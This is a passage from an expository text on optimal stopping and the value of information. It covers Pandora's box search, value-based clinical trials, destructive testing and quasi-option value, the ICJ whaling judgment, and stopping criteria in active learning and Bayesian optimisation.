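The rules differ mostly at the lower end, where it would take several passes in a row to change the choice. At a cost of 5, they also differ at the top. After two passes, a third test is worth very little on its own, but under full look-ahead the manager buys it anyway, because a failure could lead to more testing instead of an immediate choice.

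The thresholds stay constant during testing because every test costs the same, the number of tests is unlimited, and the current belief contains all the relevant information from past results. With a deadline, the range of beliefs at which testing is worthwhile would narrow as the deadline approached, because full look-ahead is the same as the one-step rule when only one test is left.

Lehrer and Wang (2023), in *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems*, prove that a better test also widens that range. They find that it can either lengthen or shorten the average stopping time. The wider range gives the agent reason to keep looking, but a better test also moves its beliefs faster.

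How a seller charges for evidence also affects when a buyer stops. Lehrer and Wang show that fees for each report can make a buyer stop early, because the buyer counts all the fees still to come. A single payment in advance avoids this, and it earns the seller at least as much as any other scheme if the seller is no more patient than the buyer. Once the buyer has paid, stopping saves no fees, so the buyer stops only because of delay, a deadline or because further evidence could no longer change the choice.

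### Opening boxes

So far the manager has had one kind of test and one unknown state, but an agent often has to choose what to examine as well as when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. For each box, she knows the probability of each possible prize and the cost of opening it. She can open as many boxes as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best prize she finds.

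Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price. This is the prize z that Pandora would have to hold already to be indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, z solves

cost of opening = expected value of max(0, prize − z)

The searcher keeps opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

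His example is a firm that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha looks better by most measures. If the firm could develop only one, alpha would earn 62.5 on average and omega 28. These figures leave out the interest and development times that Weitzman includes.

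Ranking by reservation price, however, puts omega first. Alpha's reservation price is 70, since 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15, and omega's is 140, since 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20. Starting with omega earns 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. Weitzman's figures, which include interest and delay, are 56.3 and 55.9. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains that if the searcher opens the safer box first, here alpha, the best next step is to open the other whatever the first one contains. If omega comes first and succeeds, the firm can stop without paying for alpha. Only a box's good outcomes affect its place in the order, because only they might end the search.

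Surprisingly, this works even though the reservation price is a one-step calculation, which compares taking a sure prize with opening one box and then stopping, and leaves out the other boxes. It works because opening one box reveals nothing about the others and the best prize in hand can never get worse. Once Pandora has a good enough prize to stop, nothing she could find would give her a reason to resume.

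The batch has neither feature. Each tested part is evidence about the same state, so a result changes what the manager should expect from the next part, and a failure can undo the effect of earlier passes. Weitzman warns that the best strategy can become very complicated when the contents of the boxes are correlated. His rule can also fail if Pandora may open only some of the boxes. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping point can change if Pandora may take a box without looking inside. Machine learning researchers have nonetheless adapted the rule to correlated problems. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to choose which expensive experiment to run next.

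### A clinical trial with a price on each patient

Stephen Chick, Martin Forster and Paolo Pertile developed a stopping rule of this kind for clinical trials that compare two treatments. It compares the cost of recruiting another pair of patients, one for each treatment, with the expected benefit to all the later patients whose care will depend on the result. *Cost-effective clinical trial design* (Forster, Brealey and colleagues, 2021) applied the rule to data from ProFHER, a completed British trial that tested whether surgery or a sling was better for a broken upper arm near the shoulder. The trial recruited 125 pairs of patients and cost about £1.47 million.

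The researchers valued a year of life in full health at £20,000 so they could compare health with money, and estimated that each pair cost £4,080 to recruit and follow. They started with no preference for either treatment and gave that starting belief little weight. Results took a year to arrive, and the trial would have recruited another 47 pairs in that time. The rule therefore has to allow for recruited patients whose results are still unknown.

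The researchers found that checking the results after every ten pairs would have stopped recruitment at 107 pairs, 14% fewer than in the actual trial. The recommendation would still have been that surgery was not cost-effective. Stopping then would have saved about £73,000, only 5% of the budget, because much of the money went on things that didn't depend on the number of patients.

One trial's result depends partly on chance, so Forster and colleagues also resampled its data to create 5,000 simulated trials, each allowed to run to 250 pairs. On average these stopped at 77 pairs, 38% fewer than in the actual trial, and saved 13% of the budget. The sling was the recommended treatment in 92% of them. Running every simulated trial to 250 pairs raised that figure to 99.3% but cost about £706,000 more per trial, which was more than the extra confidence was worth under the model's assumptions.

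The assumptions call for some caution. Forster and colleagues estimated the cost of a pair by assuming that half the spending during recruitment and follow-up varied with the number of patients. About 37% of the imitation trials stopped at the first check, with less than half the actual trial's sample, and they doubt that such a small trial would persuade surgeons to change their practice. If it didn't, later patients would not receive the benefit included in the rule's calculation. The model addresses what the health service should recommend, but surgeons then decide whether to follow the recommendation.

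A value-based rule can call for as much research as the original trial design, or more. In *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design*, Welch, Forster and colleagues (2024) applied such a rule to HERO, a trial of a drug for arthritis in the hand. The two treatments looked almost equally cost-effective, and the trial would have run to its full 124 pairs. For CACTUS, a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, Flight and colleagues report that the rule would have raised the average sample from 95 pairs to 166. The cost would have risen from £1.22 million to £2.66 million, but the expected net benefit would have risen by £6.8 million, so more evidence was still worth buying when the original trial stopped.

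### The cost of working it out

None of these rules account for the computation needed to apply them. The batch needs little, because the manager only has to track the number of passes and failures, not their order. When the order does matter, the computation grows very quickly with the number of observations. With ten possible results per observation and 20 observations, backward induction has to cover 10²⁰ histories, which *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives as an example of a problem too large for a computer.

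In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat a step of computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's later actions, minus the loss from the delay. A chess program should keep analysing a position only while further analysis is likely enough to improve its move to justify the time. This resembles the value of an observation, except that the program gets no new information about the world and only works out more of what follows from the information it already has.

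Their practical methods apply the one-step rule to computations, estimating the value of each as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. They have the same weakness, because a single step of analysis may be unable to change the move when several steps together could.

Estimating the value of a computation also risks a regress, because the estimate is itself a computation. The agent could ask whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. The manager faces a small version of this problem. When each test costs 8, full look-ahead earns 1.5 more per batch than the one-step rule, so it is worth using only if the extra calculation costs less than 1.5 per batch. But the manager can't know that the gain is 1.5 without doing the calculation.

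An agent can end the regress by following some procedure without first asking whether it is worth following. Russell and Wefald use estimates that take little computation. Someone can also do the longer calculations in advance. The manager can calculate the two thresholds once and use them for every similar batch, and researchers using the clinical-trial rule compute its stopping boundary before the first results arrive. This spreads the work over many decisions, but the thresholds are right only while the payoffs, the costs and the reliability of the test stay the same.

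Two quick checks can also settle many cases without full look-ahead. If the next test alone is worth more than it costs, the manager should buy it. If even perfect information is worth less than the cost of one test, the manager should stop. At a cost of 8, the first check settles the decision for beliefs between 0.52 and 0.86, and the second for beliefs below 0.08 or above 0.96. The manager has to decide how much more thought to give the batch only for the remaining beliefs.

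## When observing destroys the thing observed

Each test in the batch problem costs 8. Suppose 3 of that pays for the work and 5 is the value of the part the test destroys. An agent that counts only the 3 will test far more parts under the same stopping rule.

After two passes, when the probability of a good batch is 0.92, an agent using full look-ahead ships if it counts the cost of a test as 8, but keeps testing if it counts it as 3. At 3, the third test is worth its cost only because further tests would be well worth buying if the part failed. By the agent's accounts, continuing is worth 3.6 more than shipping. But continuing takes 1.6 tests on average, which destroy parts worth 8, so the factory ends up 4.4 worse off than if it had shipped.

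The gap is similar over the whole problem:

| Cost the agent counts per test | Keep testing if the probability of a good batch is | Parts destroyed per batch | Average payoff by the agent's accounts | Average payoff after all costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | From 0.31 to 0.88 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 3 | From 0.11 to 0.96 | 4.3 | 50.5 | 29.2 |

The agent that leaves out the parts plans further ahead than the one-step rule, but it earns the factory less than either that rule (33.1) or testing a fixed sample of two (31.1).

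So any protection the rule gives the parts comes from the cost term. An agent that places no value on them may still stop early because testing is expensive, but it has less reason to stop as testing gets cheaper. The same problem arises when the parts belong to someone else and the agent's payoffs don't include their loss.

### Acceptance sampling

Some quality tests destroy the item, as when an inspector blows a fuse, fires a round of ammunition or pulls a weld apart. Testing every item in a lot this way would show exactly how good the lot had been but leave nothing to sell. Manufacturers therefore use acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample and accepts the lot if the number of failures stays within a set limit.

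In the batch problem, if a test cost only 3 because the part survived it, the best fixed plan would be to test five parts and ship if at most one failed. At the full cost of 8, when the test destroys the part, the best fixed plan is to test two and ship only if both pass. With the smaller sample, the manager scraps 19% of good batches instead of 8% and ships 16% of bad ones instead of 9%. Standard sampling tables also have special inspection levels for destructive or expensive tests, which allow smaller samples and larger risks.

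The value of perfect information, 60 for the batch, also limits how many parts are worth destroying. Each part is worth 5, so a plan that destroys more than 12 per batch on average can't pay for itself, even if the work is free.

These calculations use the same price for every part, although a part from a batch heading for scrap is worth less than 5. A single price is still a reasonable approximation when the parts are interchangeable, because if the manager destroys one, he or she can get much the same evidence from another tomorrow.

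### Losing later evidence and later choices

Destroying the only object of its kind also prevents people from learning more from it later, perhaps with a better method, and rules out any later choice that depends on still having it. The object's present value, or the price of a substitute, may not include either loss.

Economists worked out how to count these losses for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year considered developments that no one can undo, at a time when their future costs and benefits are still uncertain. Arrow and Fisher introduced the term quasi-option value for what the prospect of learning adds to the value of preservation:

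quasi-option value = value of preserving now and learning before the next choice − value of preserving now without learning

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with two periods. Developing a site costs 1 and brings a benefit of either 4 or 0, with equal probability. The planner can develop now or wait one period, and if the planner waits, the true benefit will become clear before the next choice. Suppose a payoff one period later counts for 90% of the same payoff today:

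| Plan | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Develop now | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 |
| Wait, then choose without having learned anything | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Wait, then develop only if the benefit is 4 | 0.9 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.35 |

The quasi-option value is 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45. A planner who overlooks the prospect of learning will develop now, because 1 is more than 0.9, while one who accounts for it will wait.

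Quasi-option value differs slightly from the value of information defined earlier, as Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Without learning, the planner's best option is to develop now for a payoff of 1, so the prospect of learning raises the payoff of the whole decision by only 0.35. Quasi-option value is larger here because it compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning, which is worse than developing now.

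In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development that corrects the choice of someone who ignores future information. They agree with A. Myrick Freeman, one of their critics, that it is a product of a well-structured decision analysis, not an input. An agent that uses full look-ahead, including later choices in its decision set, has therefore already counted quasi-option value and shouldn't add it again. If the agent considers only today's choice, it leaves this value out and will underestimate the loss from destroying the object.

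In Arrow and Fisher's model, where benefits are proportional to the amount preserved, the prospect of learning favours preservation. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when the decision maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### When destroying part of something is a way to learn about it

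In Traeger's example, the planner learns by leaving the site alone. With a destructive observation, the evidence comes from the damage. Fisher and Hanemann call the first case independent learning and the second dependent learning. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure off the Californian coast holds oil in commercial quantities. Biologists, by contrast, can study the medicinal properties of the plants on a site without anyone building on it.

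Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if development is the only way to learn. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the information comes. Freeman had assumed that any development at all would reveal the answer, in which case a planner who wants to learn needs to develop only a tiny part of the site. If the chance of learning instead grows steadily with the area developed, the planner has to give up more of the site to improve that chance.

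Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, model a planner who can learn in both ways. In the first period, the planner chooses what share of a site to keep. Before the second period, the planner may or may not learn whether keeping it is worthwhile, and then decides how much of the remainder to develop. The probability of learning in time is

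π = q + λ(1 − k)

where k is the share kept in the first period, q is the probability that outside research will provide the answer, and λ is the most that development can add to that probability. Developing the whole site would give the best chance of an answer, but would leave nothing to use it on.

They define the Testing Value as the expected payoff when the planner can learn from both research and development, minus the expected payoff when the planner can learn only from research. It can't be negative, because the planner can always choose the share that would have been best with research alone.

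This extra way of learning sometimes leads the planner to develop less, not more. Suppose that keeping the whole site costs 24 in the first period, because the planner gives up the income from developing it. In the second period, keeping it gains 100 in a favourable state and loses 200 in an unfavourable one, and the two states are equally likely. A planner who still doesn't know the state will therefore develop whatever remains. Research has a 40% chance of giving the answer in time, and development can raise that chance by up to 40 percentage points.

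With research alone, keeping the site has an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, which is less than the 24 it costs, so the planner develops everything. If development can also provide the answer, the planner does best to develop 60% of the site, which raises the chance of learning to 64%. Keeping the whole site at that chance would be worth 0.64 × 0.5 × 100 − 24 = 8, so keeping 40% of it is worth 3.2.

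If keeping the site costs only 16, the result reverses:

| First-period cost of keeping the whole site | Share kept with research alone | Share kept if development also gives evidence | Testing Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0% | 40% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 100% | 60% | 3.2 |

Learning by development therefore saves part of a site the planner would otherwise have developed completely, but it also leads the planner to develop part of a site they would otherwise have kept. Attanasi and Montesano find that research reduces the amount of testing in both cases. If the research's chance of success rises from 40% to 45%, the planner keeps 46% of the site in the first case and 66% in the second. The Testing Value rises to 4.3 in the first case and falls to 2.3 in the second. They conclude that policymakers should pay more attention to learning by development where much outside research has already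 been done, since a small test can then save much of the resource.

The model fits a site the planner can divide, where developing one part leaves the rest as valuable as before. It fits a painting or an animal less well, because 40% of either is not worth 40% of the whole.

### Whaling in the Antarctic

The 1946 whaling convention allows governments to issue permits for killing whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the ban on commercial whaling does not apply to whaling under these permits. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice decided a case that Australia brought against Japan over such permits. The judgment is a rare example of a court examining how many animals a research programme needed to kill.

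The programme, JARPA II, began in 2005. Its annual targets were 850 minke whales (give or take 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. An earlier programme, JARPA, had killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years, with an annual target of about 400 by the end. JARPA II was meant to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks and improve the method for managing minke stocks. Japan set no end date, saying that monitoring the ecosystem required continuing research.

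Monitoring an ecosystem is close to trying to learn everything about it. Killing another whale will usually add a little information, so the aim alone doesn't determine when to stop. The court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and it expected Japan to explain why they were. It didn't judge whether the aims were important or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them.

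Both sides agreed that researchers can't examine a whale's internal organs or stomach contents without killing it. The court therefore found that using lethal methods was not unreasonable in itself, and examined the scale of their use. It found no evidence that Japan had studied whether more use of non-lethal methods, such as skin sampling or satellite tracking, could reduce the number of whales killed.

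Japan's researchers had calculated how many whales they would need for each measurement. One was the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If this began at 90%, the numbers required were:

| Yearly fall the researchers want to detect | Whales per year in a 6-year study | Whales per year in a 12-year study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

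To detect a yearly fall of 1.5%, a six-year study would kill 3,978 whales and a twelve-year study 1,044. The shorter study would detect the trend six years sooner but kill 2,934 more whales. That could be justified if an urgent decision depended on the answer, but Japan's research plan didn't explain why it used six years for minke whales, and Japan gave different reasons during the case. For most measurements, the plan also gave little reason for choosing one rate of change to detect over another that would have required fewer whales. An expert called by Australia testified that a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

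The targets for the other two species, by contrast, were too low by Japan's own calculations. With the twelve-year period Japan used for them, it needed at least 131 whales of each species per year to detect a particular change in the age of maturity, but the target was 50. The court doubted that such small samples could produce useful results, although Japan had justified the larger minke catch by the need to study competition among all three species.

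The actual catch raised further doubts about the targets. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season, but it averaged about 450 a year and killed only 103 in the 2012–13 season. Over seven seasons, it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed much of the shortfall in minke whales on sabotage by activists and a fire on its main ship. It also argued that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if the research took longer or was less accurate. The International Court of Justice saw this argument as another reason to doubt that the programme needed 850 minke whales a year. Japan had never changed the aims or the targets to match its catch. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two.

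Money may also have influenced the number. The convention allows the sale of meat from whales killed for research, and a paper that Japan cited called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. In a value-of-information calculation, income from the meat would offset the cost of each observation, so killing the whale could make further research cheaper. The court accepted such sales but held that a government may not fund research by killing more whales than is reasonable for its research aims.

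The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", even though the programme's activities could broadly count as science. They ordered Japan to revoke any existing permits under JARPA II and issue no more. They did not rule out lethal research under a different programme.

The court's reasoning resembles a value-of-information calculation in that the court wanted evidence explaining why Japan had chosen this sample size over others that would kill far fewer whales. But the court didn't assign a value to a whale or ask whether detecting a 1.5% fall in pregnancies would change a catch limit or any other decision. Because the court took the research aims as given, a programme with more ambitious aims and a better-documented plan might pass its test while killing just as many whales.

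### When the stakes justify destruction

A value-of-information rule does assign the object a value, but if that value is finite, a sufficiently valuable test can outweigh it. Suppose the manager has only one, irreplaceable part to test. Destroying it would cost 10,000, including the loss of later evidence and later choices, and the work would cost another 3. The test is worth 29 in the original problem, so the manager should leave the part alone.

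If every payoff from the batch were 345 times as large, a good batch would earn 34,500 and a bad one would lose 69,000. With the same probabilities, the test would also be worth 345 times as much, or 10,005, so by the rule the manager should destroy the part. Even if losing the part cost a million, large enough payoffs would lead to the same recommendation.

The exception is a test that couldn't change the choice. At a starting belief of 0.28, for example, the test would still be worth nothing even if all the payoffs were multiplied by a million.

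Quasi-option value doesn't remove this limit, because it adds only a finite amount to the loss from destruction. In Traeger's example, if a payoff one period later counts for 60% of the same payoff today instead of 90%, waiting to learn is worth 0.9 and developing at once is worth 1, so the planner should develop at once. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

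Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that must eventually learn to act optimally in every possible environment has to try everything. Even without such an ambitious goal, the manager will destroy the part if a test could change the choice and the payoffs are large enough. A designer who wants the object to survive whatever the stakes has to forbid the test.

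## Stopping rules in active learning, optimisation and document review

Machine learning researchers face the manager's problem whenever they pay for labels. To train a program that looks for cancer in mammograms, for example, they need images that a radiologist has marked as showing cancer or not. Hospitals have plenty of images, but a radiologist's time is expensive. In active learning, the program (the learner) chooses which images the radiologist should label. It trains on a few labelled images, picks the unlabelled ones that look most informative, gets their labels and trains again.

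Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, gives a simple example of how many labels can be saved by choosing which points to label. Suppose every number below an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 has one label, and every number above it has the other. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth takes on the order of a thousand labels if the points are chosen at random, but only about ten if each point is the midpoint of the remaining interval.

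Active learning is meant to reduce labelling, but continuing it for too long can waste that saving. Researchers could measure the model's accuracy after every round, but this would require a separate set of labelled examples, and the aim is to label as few as possible. Most stopping criteria therefore rely on information already available to the learner.

### What the criteria measure

Most criteria measure one of four things:

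| Measure | Typical rule | Does it refer to a decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining uncertainty | Stop when the learner is confident about the examples still unlabelled | No |
| Stability of predictions | Stop when retraining hardly changes the predictions | No |
| Estimated error | Stop when the learner's estimate of its own error rate is low enough | Only if the cost of errors sets the limit |
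| Bound on further improvement | Stop when more labels can reduce the error only slightly | Only if someone compares the reduction with the price of a label |

A stopping rule based on uncertainty still aims to learn everything, but it accepts a set amount of remaining uncertainty. *BALD-SAM* (2026) describes a program that outlines objects in images with a person's help. It stops asking for help when its total uncertainty falls below a preset level, when no remaining location offers more than a preset information gain, or after 20 prompts. The first two limits are amounts of information, and neither depends on how the outline will be used.

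Information gain may add little even as a guide to accuracy. *When, Where, How* (2026) tested a rule that stopped each run once the largest available information gain fell below a threshold. At one threshold, the runs used 39.6% of their label budget on average and scored 0.493 on κ, a measure of agreement. Stopping every run at 39.6% of its budget scored 0.483, and using the whole budget scored 0.578. The information-based rule did not beat the fixed fraction by more than 0.010 at any threshold.

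Stability criteria compare successive versions of the model. One of the best known, called stabilizing predictions, has the last few versions label the same set of examples and stops learning when their labels agree almost perfectly. Nobody has to label these examples by hand, but *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) reports that the choice of examples substantially affects when learning stops. Engineers use the same idea when estimating the chance of a rare failure. The method in *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) stops when the last few estimates differ by less than a set percentage.

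The other two measures come closer to measuring a payoff because they concern mistakes. A learner can estimate its error rate by averaging, over the unlabelled examples, the probability that its best guess is wrong. Hino also describes a method he developed with Hideaki Ishibashi, which calculates an upper limit on how much a new label can have reduced the expected error and stops when that limit has levelled off. To turn either measure into a value-of-information rule, someone still has to put a value on avoiding an error.

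Without that step, the threshold is arbitrary. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) uses the same threshold for every task, chosen at the point where further labels typically add less than 0.2% to accuracy. Whether a gain of 0.2% justifies the cost of more labels depends on how many predictions the model will make and what happens when one is wrong.

### Putting a price on errors and labels

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, made the first large comparison of stopping criteria that took these costs into account. They tested 13 criteria on nine datasets with three kinds of model, and scored each by

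C = (1 − a)mn + jl

where a is the model's accuracy when learning stops, m is the cost of a wrong prediction, n is the number of predictions the model will make in its lifetime, j is the number of labels used and l is the price of a label. The first term is the expected cost of the model's mistakes, and the second is the bill for labels.

For support vector machines, the model type examined most closely, the best criterion depended on the balance between the cost of labels and the cost of errors. When neither cost dominated, the criterion called stabilizing predictions was the most reliable. When labels were cheap compared with errors, two stricter criteria did best. One, called classification change, waits until no prediction on the unlabelled examples changes between rounds, and the other waits until overall uncertainty is very low. When labels were expensive, criteria that stop while accuracy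 is still rising quickly did better.

Two of their examples show how far apart the costs can be:

| | Mammogram screening | Targeted advertising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions over the model's lifetime | 336,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of a wrong prediction | $10,742 | $20 |
| Price of a label | $13.60 | $1 |
| Labels worth buying for one more percentage point of accuracy | Up to 2.65 million | Up to 400 |
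| Best criteria | Expected error, overall uncertainty, classification change | Classification change, stabilizing predictions |

The fourth row follows from the cost formula. One percentage point of accuracy in the mammogram example is worth about $36 million. The largest dataset in the comparison had 58,509 examples, so at these costs it would make sense to label all of them for a gain of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

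The results depend on the type of model. With neural networks, a criterion that checks accuracy on newly labelled examples replaced the one based on stabilizing predictions in the middle range of costs. Seven of the 13 criteria failed to stop in at least one test, and one based on entropy stopped in only 11% of tests.

The formula helps a user pick a criterion, but the criterion itself does not account for costs. If the price of a label doubles halfway through, the stabilizing predictions criterion will still stop at the same point. In 2008, Christos Dimitrakakis and Christian Savu-Krohn published a rule that did include the relative cost of errors and labels. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues mentioned it but left it out of their comparison because it needs randomly chosen examples, which give up much of the benefit of active learning. They recommended more work on criteria that include costs.

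Most research on active learning has focused on which examples to label. In *The Speed-up Factor*, Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026) reviewed 306 papers from 2017 to 2024 that tested ways of choosing examples. Of these, 169 compared the methods' final performance at a fixed budget, and only 26 compared how many labels the methods needed to reach a set performance. Research on planning experiments has a similar gap. According to *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), most methods that plan a sequence of experiments fix its length in advance, while those that plan one step at a time usually run until the budget runs out or some outside rule stops them.

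### Buying labels to make a choice

Several methods from 2026 include a price or a choice in the stopping rule. The simplest is in *AdaStop* (2026), where testers label a neural network's outputs to find its mistakes. If a label costs c, a discovered mistake is worth v, and a fraction r of recent labels revealed one, the next label is worth about r × v. The tester should stop when r falls below c/v. In the experiments, this rule found 65–84% of the mistakes while saving 70–91% of the labelling budget. However, a simpler rule, stopping after 50 labels in a row without a mistake, had the best net value. Both rules depend on mistakes becoming rarer as testing continues. The value v is also the same for every mistake, whether or not finding it leads anyone to change the network.

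Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, connect the labels to a later choice. Their system filters a large table of records with language models, for instance to find every accurate summary. A cheap model scores each record. The system accepts high-scoring records, rejects low-scoring ones and sends the rest to an expensive model. To set the two cut-offs, it first has the expensive model label a sample. A larger sample allows the cut-offs to be closer together, which leaves fewer records for the expensive model later.

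The system stops labelling when

expected saving per label = Δr × (N − n) / 2n

is no greater than 1 − r. Here N is the number of records, n is the number already labelled, r is the share of records that would go to the expensive model under the current cut-offs, and Δr is the most that unlimited labelling could reduce that share. The cost of a label is 1 − r calls instead of 1, because a fraction r of the sampled records would have gone to the expensive model anyway.

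Suppose there are 10,000 records, r is 0.4 and Δr is 0.1. After 500 labels, one more saves about 0.95 later calls and uses 0.6, so the system should continue. If r and Δr are still the same after 1,000 labels, one more saves only 0.45, so the system should stop. With a table ten times as large, it would continue at that point, because better cut-offs would apply to many more records.

Checking results repeatedly can also undermine a guarantee of accuracy. If researchers apply an ordinary statistical test after every batch and stop as soon as it passes, it may have passed by luck. Marchant and colleagues use tests designed to remain valid whenever sampling stops. Their system matched or beat the only other method with reliable guarantees on 39 of 42 benchmarks, and needed as little as a fifth of the calls to the expensive model. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how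 much the stopping rule contributed. The rule also doesn't calculate what the accuracy target should be. The user sets the target, and the rule is only designed to meet it at the lowest cost.

A learner may also need labels just to choose between models. The method in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) stops once the labels prove which model is better by the chosen standard. In one example, a test that used the labels to compare the models directly needed 73 labels, and one that estimated each model's risk separately needed 106. With hindsight, about 50 would have been enough. The rule does not account for how much the choice matters, so it can use many labels to separate two models that are almost equally good.

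Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, avoid this with PORTAL, a program that chooses how to adapt an image classifier to changing conditions. A given adjustment may help with one batch of images and do damage on the next. PORTAL buys labels for a few images, sees which version of the classifier gets them right, and uses the best version on the rest of the batch. It stops in either of two situations:

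- No sequence of labels it can still afford would put another version ahead of the current leader.
- The next label costs at least as much as an upper bound on the value of perfect information.

The first test accounts for labels beyond the next one, so it doesn't have the one-step rule's weakness after a failed part. PORTAL stops only if the rival would still lose even if every remaining label favoured it.

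The bound in the second test is easiest to see with one rival. If d is the leader's estimated lead in accuracy and s is the standard deviation of that estimate, perfect information is worth at most

(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

With a lead of 4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 3, the bound is half a percentage point. PORTAL should stop if a label costs more than that in the same units, even though the rival could easily be better.

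Zhang and colleagues compared PORTAL with a rule that keeps buying labels until the best version is known with confidence. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, PORTAL used 140 labels and reached 59.35% accuracy, while the confidence rule used 392.8 and reached 59.39%. Almost all the saving came from PORTAL's first test. Removing the second test changed nothing at the label price used in the main experiment. When both rules began every batch with the same evidence, PORTAL needed 85.6 labels. Buying five more labels after PORTAL stopped changed the choice of version 0.31% of the time and didn't improve average accuracy.

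The confidence rule used labels to gain certainty that couldn't affect the choice, as the knowledge-seeking agent would in the batch problem. But PORTAL's conclusion that nothing can change the choice is only as reliable as its model. When Zhang and colleagues suddenly reversed the pattern of labels, a version that relied on all its past evidence requested no more labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%.

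### When to stop an expensive search

In Bayesian optimisation, an agent looks for the best settings when each trial is expensive, as in training a neural network. After every trial, it updates a probabilistic model of how well each untried setting would perform. An earlier paper by Qian Xie and others used Weitzman's reservation price to choose the next trial. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to decide when to stop.

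Suppose lower scores are better, as with error rates. Let y\* be the lowest error found so far, f(x) the unknown error of setting x, and c(x) the cost of trying it. The expected improvement from trying x is

EI(x; y\*) = expected value of max(0, y\* − f(x))

The reservation price of x is the error rate g at which trying x would be just worth its cost, so EI(x; g) = c(x). Because Weitzman's searcher wants a large prize and this agent wants a small error, the direction reverses: the agent stops when every reservation price is at least y\*. Expected improvement rises with the error the agent starts from, so g is at least y\* exactly when EI(x; y\*) is no more than c(x). The stopping rule is therefore

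stop when EI(x; y\*) ≤ c(x) for every untried setting x

For example, suppose the best error so far is 10%, and the only untried setting is equally likely to give 8% or 12%. Trying it has a 50% chance of reducing the error by 2 points, so the expected improvement is 1 point. If a trial costs the equivalent of 0.8 points, the reservation price is 9.6% and the agent should try the setting. If it costs 1.2 points, the reservation price is 10.4% and the agent should stop.

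In Weitzman's problem the boxes are independent, so reservation prices never change. Here each trial is evidence about similar settings, so Xie and colleagues recalculate every price after each result. Weitzman's proof that the rule is optimal no longer applies, but they prove a weaker guarantee that, on average, the final error plus the total cost of all trials is no higher than if the agent had stopped after its first trial. This holds if the agent picks each trial by the lowest reservation price or by the highest ratio of expected improvement to cost. Under either rule, the agent only makes trials whose expected improvement at least equals their cost, so continuing never increases the expected total.

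The guarantee also caps the agent's average spending at the cost of the first trial plus the expected gap between that trial's result and the best possible one. If every trial has at least some minimum cost, the search will almost certainly end.

None of this shows that the agent searches long enough, since an agent that always stopped after one trial would also satisfy the guarantee. The rule looks only one trial ahead, so it can miss a trial whose own result isn't worth the cost but would show the agent where to look next. Xie and colleagues point out that no stronger guarantee of this kind is possible for every problem, because stopping immediately is best when trials are expensive enough.

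The experiments therefore matter more for judging the rule. To compare error with computing time, Xie and colleagues set an exchange rate, for instance 1,000 seconds for one percentage point of accuracy. They then tested the rule in three settings:

- On simulated problems with eight dimensions, where the agent's model was correct, the rule came close to the best stopping point anyone could have chosen with hindsight.
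- On LCBench, a collection of neural network training results from 35 datasets, it ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the exchange rate and how the agent chose its trials. A rule ranked at random would manage 15. It came first on 7 to 14.
- On NATS-Bench, which covers the size of a network's layers, it was competitive on one of three image datasets. On the other two, simpler rules did better, including one that stops when five trials pass without an improvement.

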